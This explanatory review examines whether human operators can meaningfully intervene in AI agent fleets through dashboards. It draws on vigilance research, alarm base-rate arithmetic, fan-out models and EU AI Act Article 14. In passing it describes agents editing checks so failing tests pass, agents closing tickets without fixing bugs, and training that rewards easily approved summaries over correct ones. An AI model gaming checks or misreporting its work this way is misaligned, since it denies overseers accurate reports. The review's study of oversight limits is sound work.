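# Can human operators intervene meaningfully in AI systems through transparency dashboards and status displays?

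## What the operator sees and what counts as a meaningful intervention

Human oversight of AI means assigning people, called operators, to watch an AI system while it runs and step in when something goes wrong. Operators typically work through a status display, or dashboard, which summarizes the system's state in a few indicators, such as error rates, activity logs, confidence scores or pass/fail marks. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production relied on similar arrangements long before AI, and many plans for safe AI now rely on them too. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that the way developers currently build and deploy agents makes the overseer's job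 harder.

### One screen, forty agents

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software company runs forty AI agents overnight to fix bugs, update code and tidy databases. One operator watches them on a screen that shows throughput, error rate, cost, test results and a queue of alerts.

Throughput is the number of tasks that agents mark as done per hour, so an agent that closes a bug report without fixing the bug raises it. The error rate covers steps that ended in an error message, such as a failed command. A command that deletes the wrong table without an error counts as a success. Cost climbs when an agent gets stuck in a loop, but many harmful actions are cheap. Test results give the share of automated checks that the code passes, so they cover only what somebody thought to check. An agent with permission to edit the checks can also make a failing check pass without fixing the fault.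 The alert queue lists conditions said to need the operator's response. Somebody had to define those conditions beforehand, and a new kind of problem may match none of them.

For more detail, the operator can open an agent's trace, the displayed record of its steps, actions and stated reasons. Sometimes this includes the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A trace takes far longer to read than five indicators, and nobody can read forty traces at once. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as a problem of allocating attention: a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so there must be criteria for when an agent should pause and ask.

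Suppose one agent, whose task is to remove duplicate customer records, starts removing similar records that aren't duplicates. It finishes its tasks, its commands run, the cost stays flat and the tests pass. This is a silent failure, a fault that leaves every displayed indicator looking normal. Watching the screen more closely would not help the operator, because she would have to look elsewhere to find the fault and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to do so.

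### Watching, responding, approving

"Human in the loop" covers at least three different roles. An operator who watches continuously has to spot problems herself. An operator who responds to alarms can do other work until one sounds, but she relies on software to detect problems. An operator who approves individual actions gets a request before each one ("delete 4,000 records?"), and the agent waits for her answer.

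The operator's roles differ in what happens when she does nothing. If she is watching continuously or responding to alarms, the system carries on, so a lapse in attention lets harm through. When an action needs her approval, it doesn't happen until she responds, so a lapse only causes a delay, at least until she gets into the habit of clicking yes. Evidence about one role may therefore not apply to another. For example, an experiment on two-hour watches is weak evidence about someone who handles sixty permission requests in a morning.

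Real jobs combine these roles and add others. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of people who use software agents, did little real-time monitoring. They planned the work with the agent beforehand, steered it and reviewed the results afterwards. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise separate real-time oversight, where someone halts or corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where developers study aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A dashboard may serve systemic oversight very well, but that is not evidence that an operator can use it to intervene in real time.

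### From first sign to effect

Intervening in a running system takes five steps. The operator must notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and then the action must take effect. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop with four steps, in which the operator monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. One reason to count the effect separately is that an operator can correctly send an AI agent a stop command and still change nothing. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, some of which take irreversible actions.

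Gaube and colleagues set out preconditions for each step. To notice a problem, the operator must receive the relevant cues on time and be able to pick them out. To diagnose it, she must interpret the cues correctly. To act, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and in a team, coordination with colleagues. The action itself must be feasible and address the risk.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, modest weaknesses compound. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. The 90% figure is hypothetical, but it shows how a post can look solid at every step and still fail about two times in five.

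Then there is the clock. The time budget is the time between the first visible sign of a problem and harm that can no longer be prevented. The intervention is in time only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(take effect) < time budget.

In the example of the deleted records, the operator could still act too late if her screen also had a graph of database size. In this case, the graph starts to fall at 2:10 and the nightly backup overwrites the last good copy at 2:40, so she has 30 minutes to stop the deletions. She takes 8 minutes to notice the drop, 12 to trace it to one agent out of forty, 6 to reach the colleague who must authorise a pause, and 1 to send the command. Deletions already in the queue run for another 5 minutes. The total is 32 minutes, so the records are lost even though she did everything right.

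The time an operator has to intervene depends on the system and its display, regardless of the operator's skill. Earlier indicators and delays before irreversible actions give the operator more time. In a silent failure, the operator has effectively no time, because the harm comes before any sign of it. Faster systems also leave less time to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* points to the difficulty of overseeing agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, particularly where agents and subagents interact.

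### Three conditions, and how to measure them

An intervention is meaningful when it is timely, rests on a correct understanding of the problem and changes the outcome, so pressing a button is not enough by itself.

Timeliness is the easiest to measure, if someone knows when the fault became visible. Researchers who plant a fault in an experiment know this to the second. They can log when the operator acted and when the action took effect, and compare both with the point of no return. After a real incident, investigators must reconstruct these times from records that may be incomplete.

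Understanding is harder to measure, because an operator can do the right thing for the wrong reason. For example, an operator who stops the system at every minor fluctuation will also stop it during every real emergency. To test understanding, a study can pause a simulation and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. It can also use two faults that look alike on the screen but require opposite actions, so that an operator who guesses is right only half the time on average. The study should also count unnecessary interventions.

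The proper way to judge an intervention's outcome is to compare it with what would have happened otherwise. An experimenter can do this by running the same fault with and without an operator, or with and without the display. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A single incident doesn't allow this comparison, so claims that an operator "prevented" something deserve some suspicion.

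### How the steps fail

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have named several common ways that operators fail to notice problems. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one keeps watch. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. Either failure can occur without the other.

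Alarms also create problems for operators. The positive predictive value of alarms is the share that point to a real problem. If 200 alarms arrive in a night and 10 matter, it is 5%. Alarm fatigue occurs when operators respond more slowly or less often to alarms after seeing many that needed no action. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, which can happen even when every alarm is true.

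Diagnosis depends on situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what comes next. The night operator might see the database shrink without connecting it to the cleanup agent. She might also make that connection and still not foresee what the backup will do at 2:40. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise a task instead of doing it. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar problem with having people monitor machines that do the job better than they can.

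Automation bias mainly affects the operator's decisions. It means following an automated recommendation, or assuming nothing is wrong because the system raised no alert, despite other available evidence. Unlike a complacent operator, who does not look at that evidence, a biased operator may see that it contradicts the system and follow the system anyway.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives these distinctions legal weight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design such systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies,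 interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article names as automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that explicit mention.

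The list covers much of the chain, down to the safe halt, but it sets no time limit or minimum detection rate. An operator can also be aware of a bias without resisting it. A provider could supply every listed capability and still leave the night operator with two minutes less than they need to intervene.

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas of use, including critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Under the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies to those areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products under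 EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk based on its purpose, regardless of human involvement, so a company cannot avoid the classification by adding an operator. The bug-fixing fleet might well fall outside Article 14, but the same agents would probably fall under it if they worked on loan applications.

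### What oversight needs, according to the EU's data protection authority

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* in 2025. The paper carries a note that its contents do not imply an EDPS policy position. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets out four necessary conditions for meaningful oversight. Operators need a means to intervene and override the system, and access to the information required to evaluate its decisions. They also need agency, or real freedom to use the override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risk that their employer's targets do not undercut.

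The paper supports its point about agency with the example of Poland's employment services, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors had formal authority to override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Improving the screen would not have removed these organisational obstacles.

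The paper recommends giving operators control early enough to react, through an interface that does not overload them, and including examples of the system's failures in their training. Because operators become less vigilant when errors are rare, it also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions and periodic checks on awareness, such as simulated anomalies. In airport security, for example, software projects fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners feedback on hits and misses.

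The paper recommends explanations but warns that they may clarify routine decisions without making people better at spotting unusual cases. It cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which incorrect treatment recommendations, accompanied by limited but easily interpretable explanations, made the clinicians' choices less accurate. The warning matters for dashboards, but most of the paper's examples involve an operator reviewing decisions about individual people one case at a time, which is a different job from overseeing a fleet of agents. Comparing the two would require standard metrics of oversight performance, which the paper calls for.

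### Which evidence answers which question

Evidence about operators comes in several kinds, and a finding that is strong on one step of the chain can be useless on another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why might people struggle to watch a reliable machine? | Whether they do, and how often |
| Laboratory experiments | Does a single change, e.g. rarer faults, cause more misses? | Whether trained staff with real stakes behave the same way |
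| Control-room simulators | Do professional crews notice and diagnose planted faults? | How they do on a dull night when nobody expects a test |
| Accident investigations | Where did the chain break although a display was present? | How often operators succeed, since successes seldom get an investigation |
| Alarm counts | How many alarms arrive, and how many need action? | Which problems raised no alarm |
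| Tests of AI signals | Does an indicator track what the model is doing? | Whether an operator would use it well |
| Experiments with people overseeing agents | Do people catch an agent's errors, and with which display? | Performance over months of routine work |
| Usage records and interviews | What do people supervising agents do in practice? | Whether a given interruption was right |
| Incident reports | What went wrong in live systems, and who or what stopped it? | Rates, because undetected and undisclosed incidents are missing |

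## What theory predicts about people who watch reliable machines

Much of the theory on this question goes back to a five-page paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder, and that the more advanced the system, the more may depend on the operator. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

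1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest.
2. The operator loses practice in the skills that the remaining tasks require.
3. An operator who isn't controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of it and needs time to form one.
4. Nobody can watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens.
5. The machine has the job because it does it better than the operator, so she cannot check its decisions as it makes them.
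6. Automation therefore leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do.

The tasks left to the operator do not form a coherent job, because all they have in common is that nobody could automate them. Usually the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call a more experienced colleague. Written procedures cannot cover every failure, so employers expect the operator to handle the rest. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

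Bainbridge illustrates lost practice with an example from process control. An experienced operator changes a setting with few actions and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

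Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who responds to an alarm doesn't get that time beforehand. In the earlier example of the deleted customer records, that preparation would have used up at least half of the operator's 30 minutes.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a nearly static display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

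The claims about skill, awareness and attention are empirical, and each could be true to a greater or lesser degree. For instance, detection can get worse after half an hour without becoming impossible. The claim about leftover tasks is also empirical, but it concerns how designers work, which they could change.

Operators can sometimes check a machine that makes better decisions than they do, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Someone who could never write a program to clean a database can still see that two customers with different birthdays are not duplicates. Bainbridge's argument that operators cannot check such a machine is therefore too strong, and it rests mostly on logic. Bainbridge reasoned that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person can only judge whether the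 result looks acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose judgement to accept. The argument is strongest where checking takes as much work as deciding.

### The same argument for AI agents

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, restates Bainbridge's argument for AI agents, drawing on existing research rather than a new experiment. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who hand work to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives, and so get worse at the thinking needed to review an agent. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, whose job was to supervise, the user of an agent often has to supervise it while also wanting the task finished.

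The paper also describes a feedback loop that has no counterpart in a 1983 chemical plant. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and may count approvals as a sign of success. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training then favours such summaries, which makes the next review even less careful. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever approval doesn't match correctness. The paper presents the loop as a possibility and does not show that it has occurred.

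Evidence cited for the loss of skill includes studies of overreliance, complaints from software developers and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. This evidence makes it plausible that people think less when a system does their work. It doesn't establish that trained overseers get worse over months on the job. Showing that would require testing the same overseers repeatedly.

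One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user must keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This difference suggests that adaptation will be slower, but doesn't rule it out. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or can lead the reader to settle on a judgement too early, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session.

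### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

If people cannot watch a quiet screen for long, software has to alert them when something happens. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 10 harmful tasks and 99,990 harmless ones. A monitor flags 95% of the harmful tasks, and a person spends three minutes on each flag. The two columns differ only in how often the monitor flags a harmless task.

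| | 1% of harmless runs flagged | 0.05% of harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms per day | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Positive predictive value | about 1% | about 16% |
| Review time per day | about 50 hours | about 3 hours |

In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags, then

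positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is this small, the positive predictive value depends almost entirely on *f*. If the monitor caught every harmful run but still flagged 1% of harmless ones, the positive predictive value would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless runs.

This is also why test results can mislead. On a test set in which half the runs are harmful, 99% of the first monitor's alarms would be true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more harmful cases than any real deployment would, so precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use. It recommends starting instead from how many alarms people can review. In the example, one person can review 160 alarms in an eight-hour shift, so the monitor can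 flag at most about 0.15% of harmless runs. Some monitors cannot reach a rate that low at any setting. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless runs, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats the length of the human review queue as a factor in choosing the threshold. The number of alarms also depends on whether the monitor checks whole runs or single actions. If it checks single actions, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

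The calculation uses an invented harm rate of one in 10,000. It also keeps detection at 95% in both columns. Raising the threshold on an existing monitor usually makes it miss more harmful runs, so the second column describes a better monitor. The result also depends on alarms arriving evenly and on three minutes always being enough to reach the right verdict.

The false alarm rate may be higher than 1%. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched other agents work and could intervene. They raised false alarms 18% of the time when watching one agent's successful runs and 8% of the time when watching successful runs by weaker agents. At 8%, the company would get about 8,000 false alarms a day. But the test covered only about thirty successful runs, and the supervisors were looking for ordinary task failures, so these rates may not apply to a monitor for rare harms.

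The assumption that the reviewer is always right matters most, because her accuracy may depend on how many alarms she gets. Suppose a sensitive monitor flags 95% of harmful runs but sends so many false alarms that she recognises only 30% of the real problems. Together they catch 28.5% of harmful runs. A cruder monitor flags only 70% but sends so few false alarms that she recognises 90% of the real problems, so together they catch 63%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model with a tiring reviewer, where safety peaks well before everything is sent to the human. Because this result comes from modelling rather than observing people, laboratory experiments have to test whether false alarms wear real operators down in this way.

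### How many machines one person can supervise

Even a true alarm helps only if somebody is free to answer it. The usual estimate of how many machines one person can handle dates from 2003, when Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined the "fan-out" of a robot team. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is roughly how long a person needs to get it going again:

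fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a machine can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help, the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. The operator gives each machine 4 minutes and returns to the first after 24 minutes, just as its 20 minutes alone run out. To supervise the forty agents in the earlier example at 4 minutes each, she would need each agent to run alone for 156 minutes.

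This works only if the machines need help at different times. If all six need it at once, the first waits 0 minutes and the others wait 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. If harm becomes irreversible after 10 minutes, she will finish with only two of them in time. This is a realistic worry for AI agents, because agents that share a model, a tool or a set of instructions can all fail when it does. Agents that are working properly can also need the same person at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that have both paused to ask the same person a question. A question that one agent could have answered for itself may delay another that only the person can answer.

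The six machines the formula allows would also keep the operator busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the 24-minute cycle, four machines would occupy her for 67% of the time and five for 83%, so four is safer than six.

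Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

An average wait of 4 minutes would reduce the predicted number of machines one operator can supervise from 6 to 3.5. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In an experiment that measured these delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The reduction was 36% for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

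The worst results came from a display that highlighted future busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they illustrate how a display that looks helpful can draw attention away from the task it supports.

*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, gives some direct support for the basic formula. People steered simulated robots through mazes, and replacing simple robots with ones that could plan a route around obstacles raised the average number of robots in use from 1.46 to 5.11. The effort per interaction, calculated from the formula, stayed about the same, as expected with an unchanged interface. The formula stopped fitting when people could barely keep one robot moving. Participants also stepped in earlier than necessary because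 they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot, so neglect time depends partly on the operator. The simulated robots never crashed, which may have made them easier to trust than real ones.

Neglect time is the hardest quantity to determine for AI agents. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a robot can approach its target at high speed while driving into a dead end, so a measure of current progress can look good when the task is going badly. The same problem arises when an agent closes tickets quickly but wrongly. False alarms reduce capacity further because each one takes up interaction time on a machine that didn't need it. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the basic fan-out model ignores false alarms.

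### When two states look the same

In the cases so far, the operator has had some evidence of the fault on her screen. In a silent failure like the cleanup agent's, she has none, because the readings are the same whether the agent is deleting true duplicates (state A) or records that merely look alike (state B).

Let *q* be the probability that she stops the agent when she sees these readings. She then stops it with probability *q* in state A and with the same probability *q* in state B. To catch more cases of B, she has to interrupt equally more cases of A. If the states are equally likely, her chance of doing the right thing is

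½(1 − *q*) + ½*q* = ½,

whatever *q* is. If B is rare, she will be right most often by never stopping the agent at all, which catches nothing. Training, sleep and motivation may change *q*, but they cannot make it differ between the two states.

The same limit applies to software. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves it for monitors that read an agent's context (all the text the agent has taken in and produced so far). If a harmless and a harmful situation produce the same context up to some moment, no monitor reading that context can tell them apart before then. Reading the model's internal activations doesn't help, because the context and the model's fixed weights determine them. The proposed remedy is to fetch the missing fact before the agent acts. Here, a second AI model reading the same log would add nothing, but the system could look up the customers' birthdays before each deletion.

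*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats the problem more generally. An observer's measurements partition a system's possible states into groups, and the observer cannot tell apart the states within a group. To distinguish them, the observer can make finer measurements or add a source of information that the system does not control. The source's independence matters when the system is an agent that can edit the tests whose results appear on the screen.

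Most real displays give partial information. Suppose the graph of deletions spikes on 30% of the nights when something is wrong and on 10% of normal nights. An operator who acts on every spike catches 30% of the problems. Even if bad nights were as common as normal ones, no rule based on the spike alone could be right more than 60% of the time.

Bainbridge described one way a dangerous state can look like a safe one. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault, which keeps the reading steady until the controller can no longer compensate. A tank with a leak and an automatic refill valve shows a normal level for as long as the valve keeps up. Similarly, an agent that retries every failed step until one succeeds can hide a failing service. The operator then sees the first sign of trouble late, when she may have little time left to intervene. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic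 systems to fail obviously instead of degrading gradually, and to do their own monitoring for unusual movements.

### What the evidence could confirm or refute

These arguments lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- People who have only monitored a system should take over more slowly and less skilfully than people who have been controlling it. Equal performance after months of monitoring would count against Bainbridge.
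- Detection should get worse within about half an hour on a quiet display. If trained operators keep it steady for a whole shift, her claim about attention is wrong or limited to certain tasks.
- When fewer of the alarms are true, operators should answer more slowly or less often. If they don't, false alarms cost working time but not accuracy.
- Delays should grow sharply when several machines need help together, even if the average workload stays the same.
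- Better training or a clearer layout should not help operators find faults that leave every reading unchanged. This follows from the mathematics, so what remains to be found out is how many real faults are of this kind. Real alarm counts have a similar role for the base-rate calculation, since the formula is certain but its inputs are not.

Theory also predicts when operators should succeed. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and she considered manual shutdown workable if the process could keep running for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process shouldn't be built. She also recommended automatic shutdown where shutting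 down is simple and cheap. Operators therefore have the best chance with obvious, fairly slow failures on systems they control or practise on often.

Some AI agents meet part of this description. A coding agent that works on a copy of the software can often pause for an hour with little harm, which gives its operator time to think. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, it recommends slowing agents down, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers. This avoids having six machines waiting at once, provided that waiting is harmless.

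Practice is harder to arrange. Operators gain experience on the job when a system often needs their help, but they get almost none from a very reliable one. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Mitchell et al. and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* both suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. These positions may be compatible if operators know that some errors are tests and soon learn which ones. An experiment could test this by comparing how often operators catch real faults, and how often they interrupt a system that is working properly, with and without planted errors.

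## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and alarms

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from his experiments, published from 1948 onward.

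### The half-hour decline

In Mackworth's clock test, a pointer moved around a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

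People missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover while they kept watching. Shalev calls the decline in detection drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Research Council's *Workload Transition* (1993), puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. According to the same chapter, many later studies found that the decline ends within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Half an hour is therefore closer to the end of the decline than to its start. A fall of 10% is also much milder than Bainbridge's claim suggests.

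A break after 30 minutes restored performance completely. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which arrived after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply after it came. Warning people to expect more signals during a danger period had no effect.

The decline also depends on what people are watching. Brighter and longer-lasting signals are easier to detect, and a fast stream of irrelevant events makes detection worse. The evidence on watching several things at once is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, performance started falling from the first signal. In others with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly fell over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. These results are not enough to predict how well an operator would monitor forty agents.

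*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that people do not detect fewer signals over time when each signal stays on. This favours dashboards, because they can mark a brief event, such as a skipped step, in red until someone deals with it. The operator may still see the mark too late, so a lasting signal helps most when there is plenty of time to intervene.

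### Why people report fewer signals

People who report fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may have become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false reports as well as correct ones. If the strength of the observer's impression varies according to a normal curve, with the same spread for signals and non-signals, then her sensitivity is

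*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-report rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean. The figures below are invented, but they show how three different changes produce nearly the same fall in hits.

| | Hit rate | False-report rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Later: more reluctant to report | 65% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Later: worse at telling signals apart | 65% | 5% | 2.0 |
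| Later: not looking a fifth of the time | 64% | 4% | 2.1 |

Researchers have argued for sixty years over which change explains the decrement. Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decrement to reluctance. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, instead found a fairly large average loss of sensitivity, 0.71 on a standardised scale. Klein and Feltmate give two reasons to doubt such results. False reports are so rare in many of these studies that estimates of sensitivity are unreliable, and someone who has stopped looking can appear to have lost sensitivity, as in the last row of the table. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies in which only reluctance and lapses of attention robustly predicted the decline.

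The distinction between lapses and reluctance matters for designers because a brighter indicator does little for an operator who isn't looking at it. Breaks or a signal that stays on would help more with lapses. Reluctance depends partly on incentives, since an operator whose manager complains about every unnecessary stop has a good reason to wait until she is sure.

### A green light and a failing gauge

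People in the clock test had nothing else to do, but most operators have other work, and software does much of the watching for them. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, recreated this situation with 24 adults in a computer flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, software monitored four gauges, each of which showed a fault four times in every ten-minute block.

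When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and only the position of the gauge's pointer showed the problem. The participant then had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press a key before it cleared itself. The display was in effect a small dashboard whose summary indicator was sometimes wrong.

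Each participant completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four half-hour sessions. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant across blocks. It detected 14 of the 16 faults in each block for half of the group and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, the group with varying reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off. The constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up.

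Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults per block or seven. People seem to have formed an opinion of the software early and stopped revising it. Consistent performance may therefore encourage complacency even when it is poor.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two such experiments with 40 people in total. The gap between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so competing work was part of the cause. An operator who clears tickets while monitoring a dashboard is in the condition that produced complacency, while one who only watches the dashboard faces the vigilance decrement instead.

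Several missed faults per block is a lot for a system that people are supposed to trust, so Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested a much rarer event in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Their software failed only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. People who also had other tasks were worse at detecting the failure, and worse still when it came late. A single failure is closer to what happens in a real monitoring job, but it yields only one hit or miss per participant, so measuring the detection rate precisely takes many people.

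### When checking less is the right choice

A missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that people should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. An operator is complacent only if she checks less often than the best strategy requires, given the system's reliability and the tradeoffs involved. Even an operator who follows that strategy will miss some failures, because she cannot look everywhere at once.

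A simple model shows how the best rate of checking changes. Suppose each check costs *c* minutes of other work, faults start at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and an undetected fault costs the equivalent of *h* minutes of work for every minute it continues. If the operator checks every *T* minutes and faults are rare, a fault lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before she finds it. Her cost per minute is then

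*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2,

which is lowest at *T* = √(2*c*/*λh*). If a check costs one minute, a fault costs two minutes per minute and one fault starts every 100 minutes, she should check every 10 minutes. If faults are a hundred times rarer, she should check every 100 minutes. She'll then take ten times as long to find the average fault, without having done anything wrong.

The objection is strong against the flight simulation. Faults lasted ten seconds, so somebody who glanced at the gauges once a minute would catch only about one in six. Parasuraman and colleagues also told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, although they added that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it.

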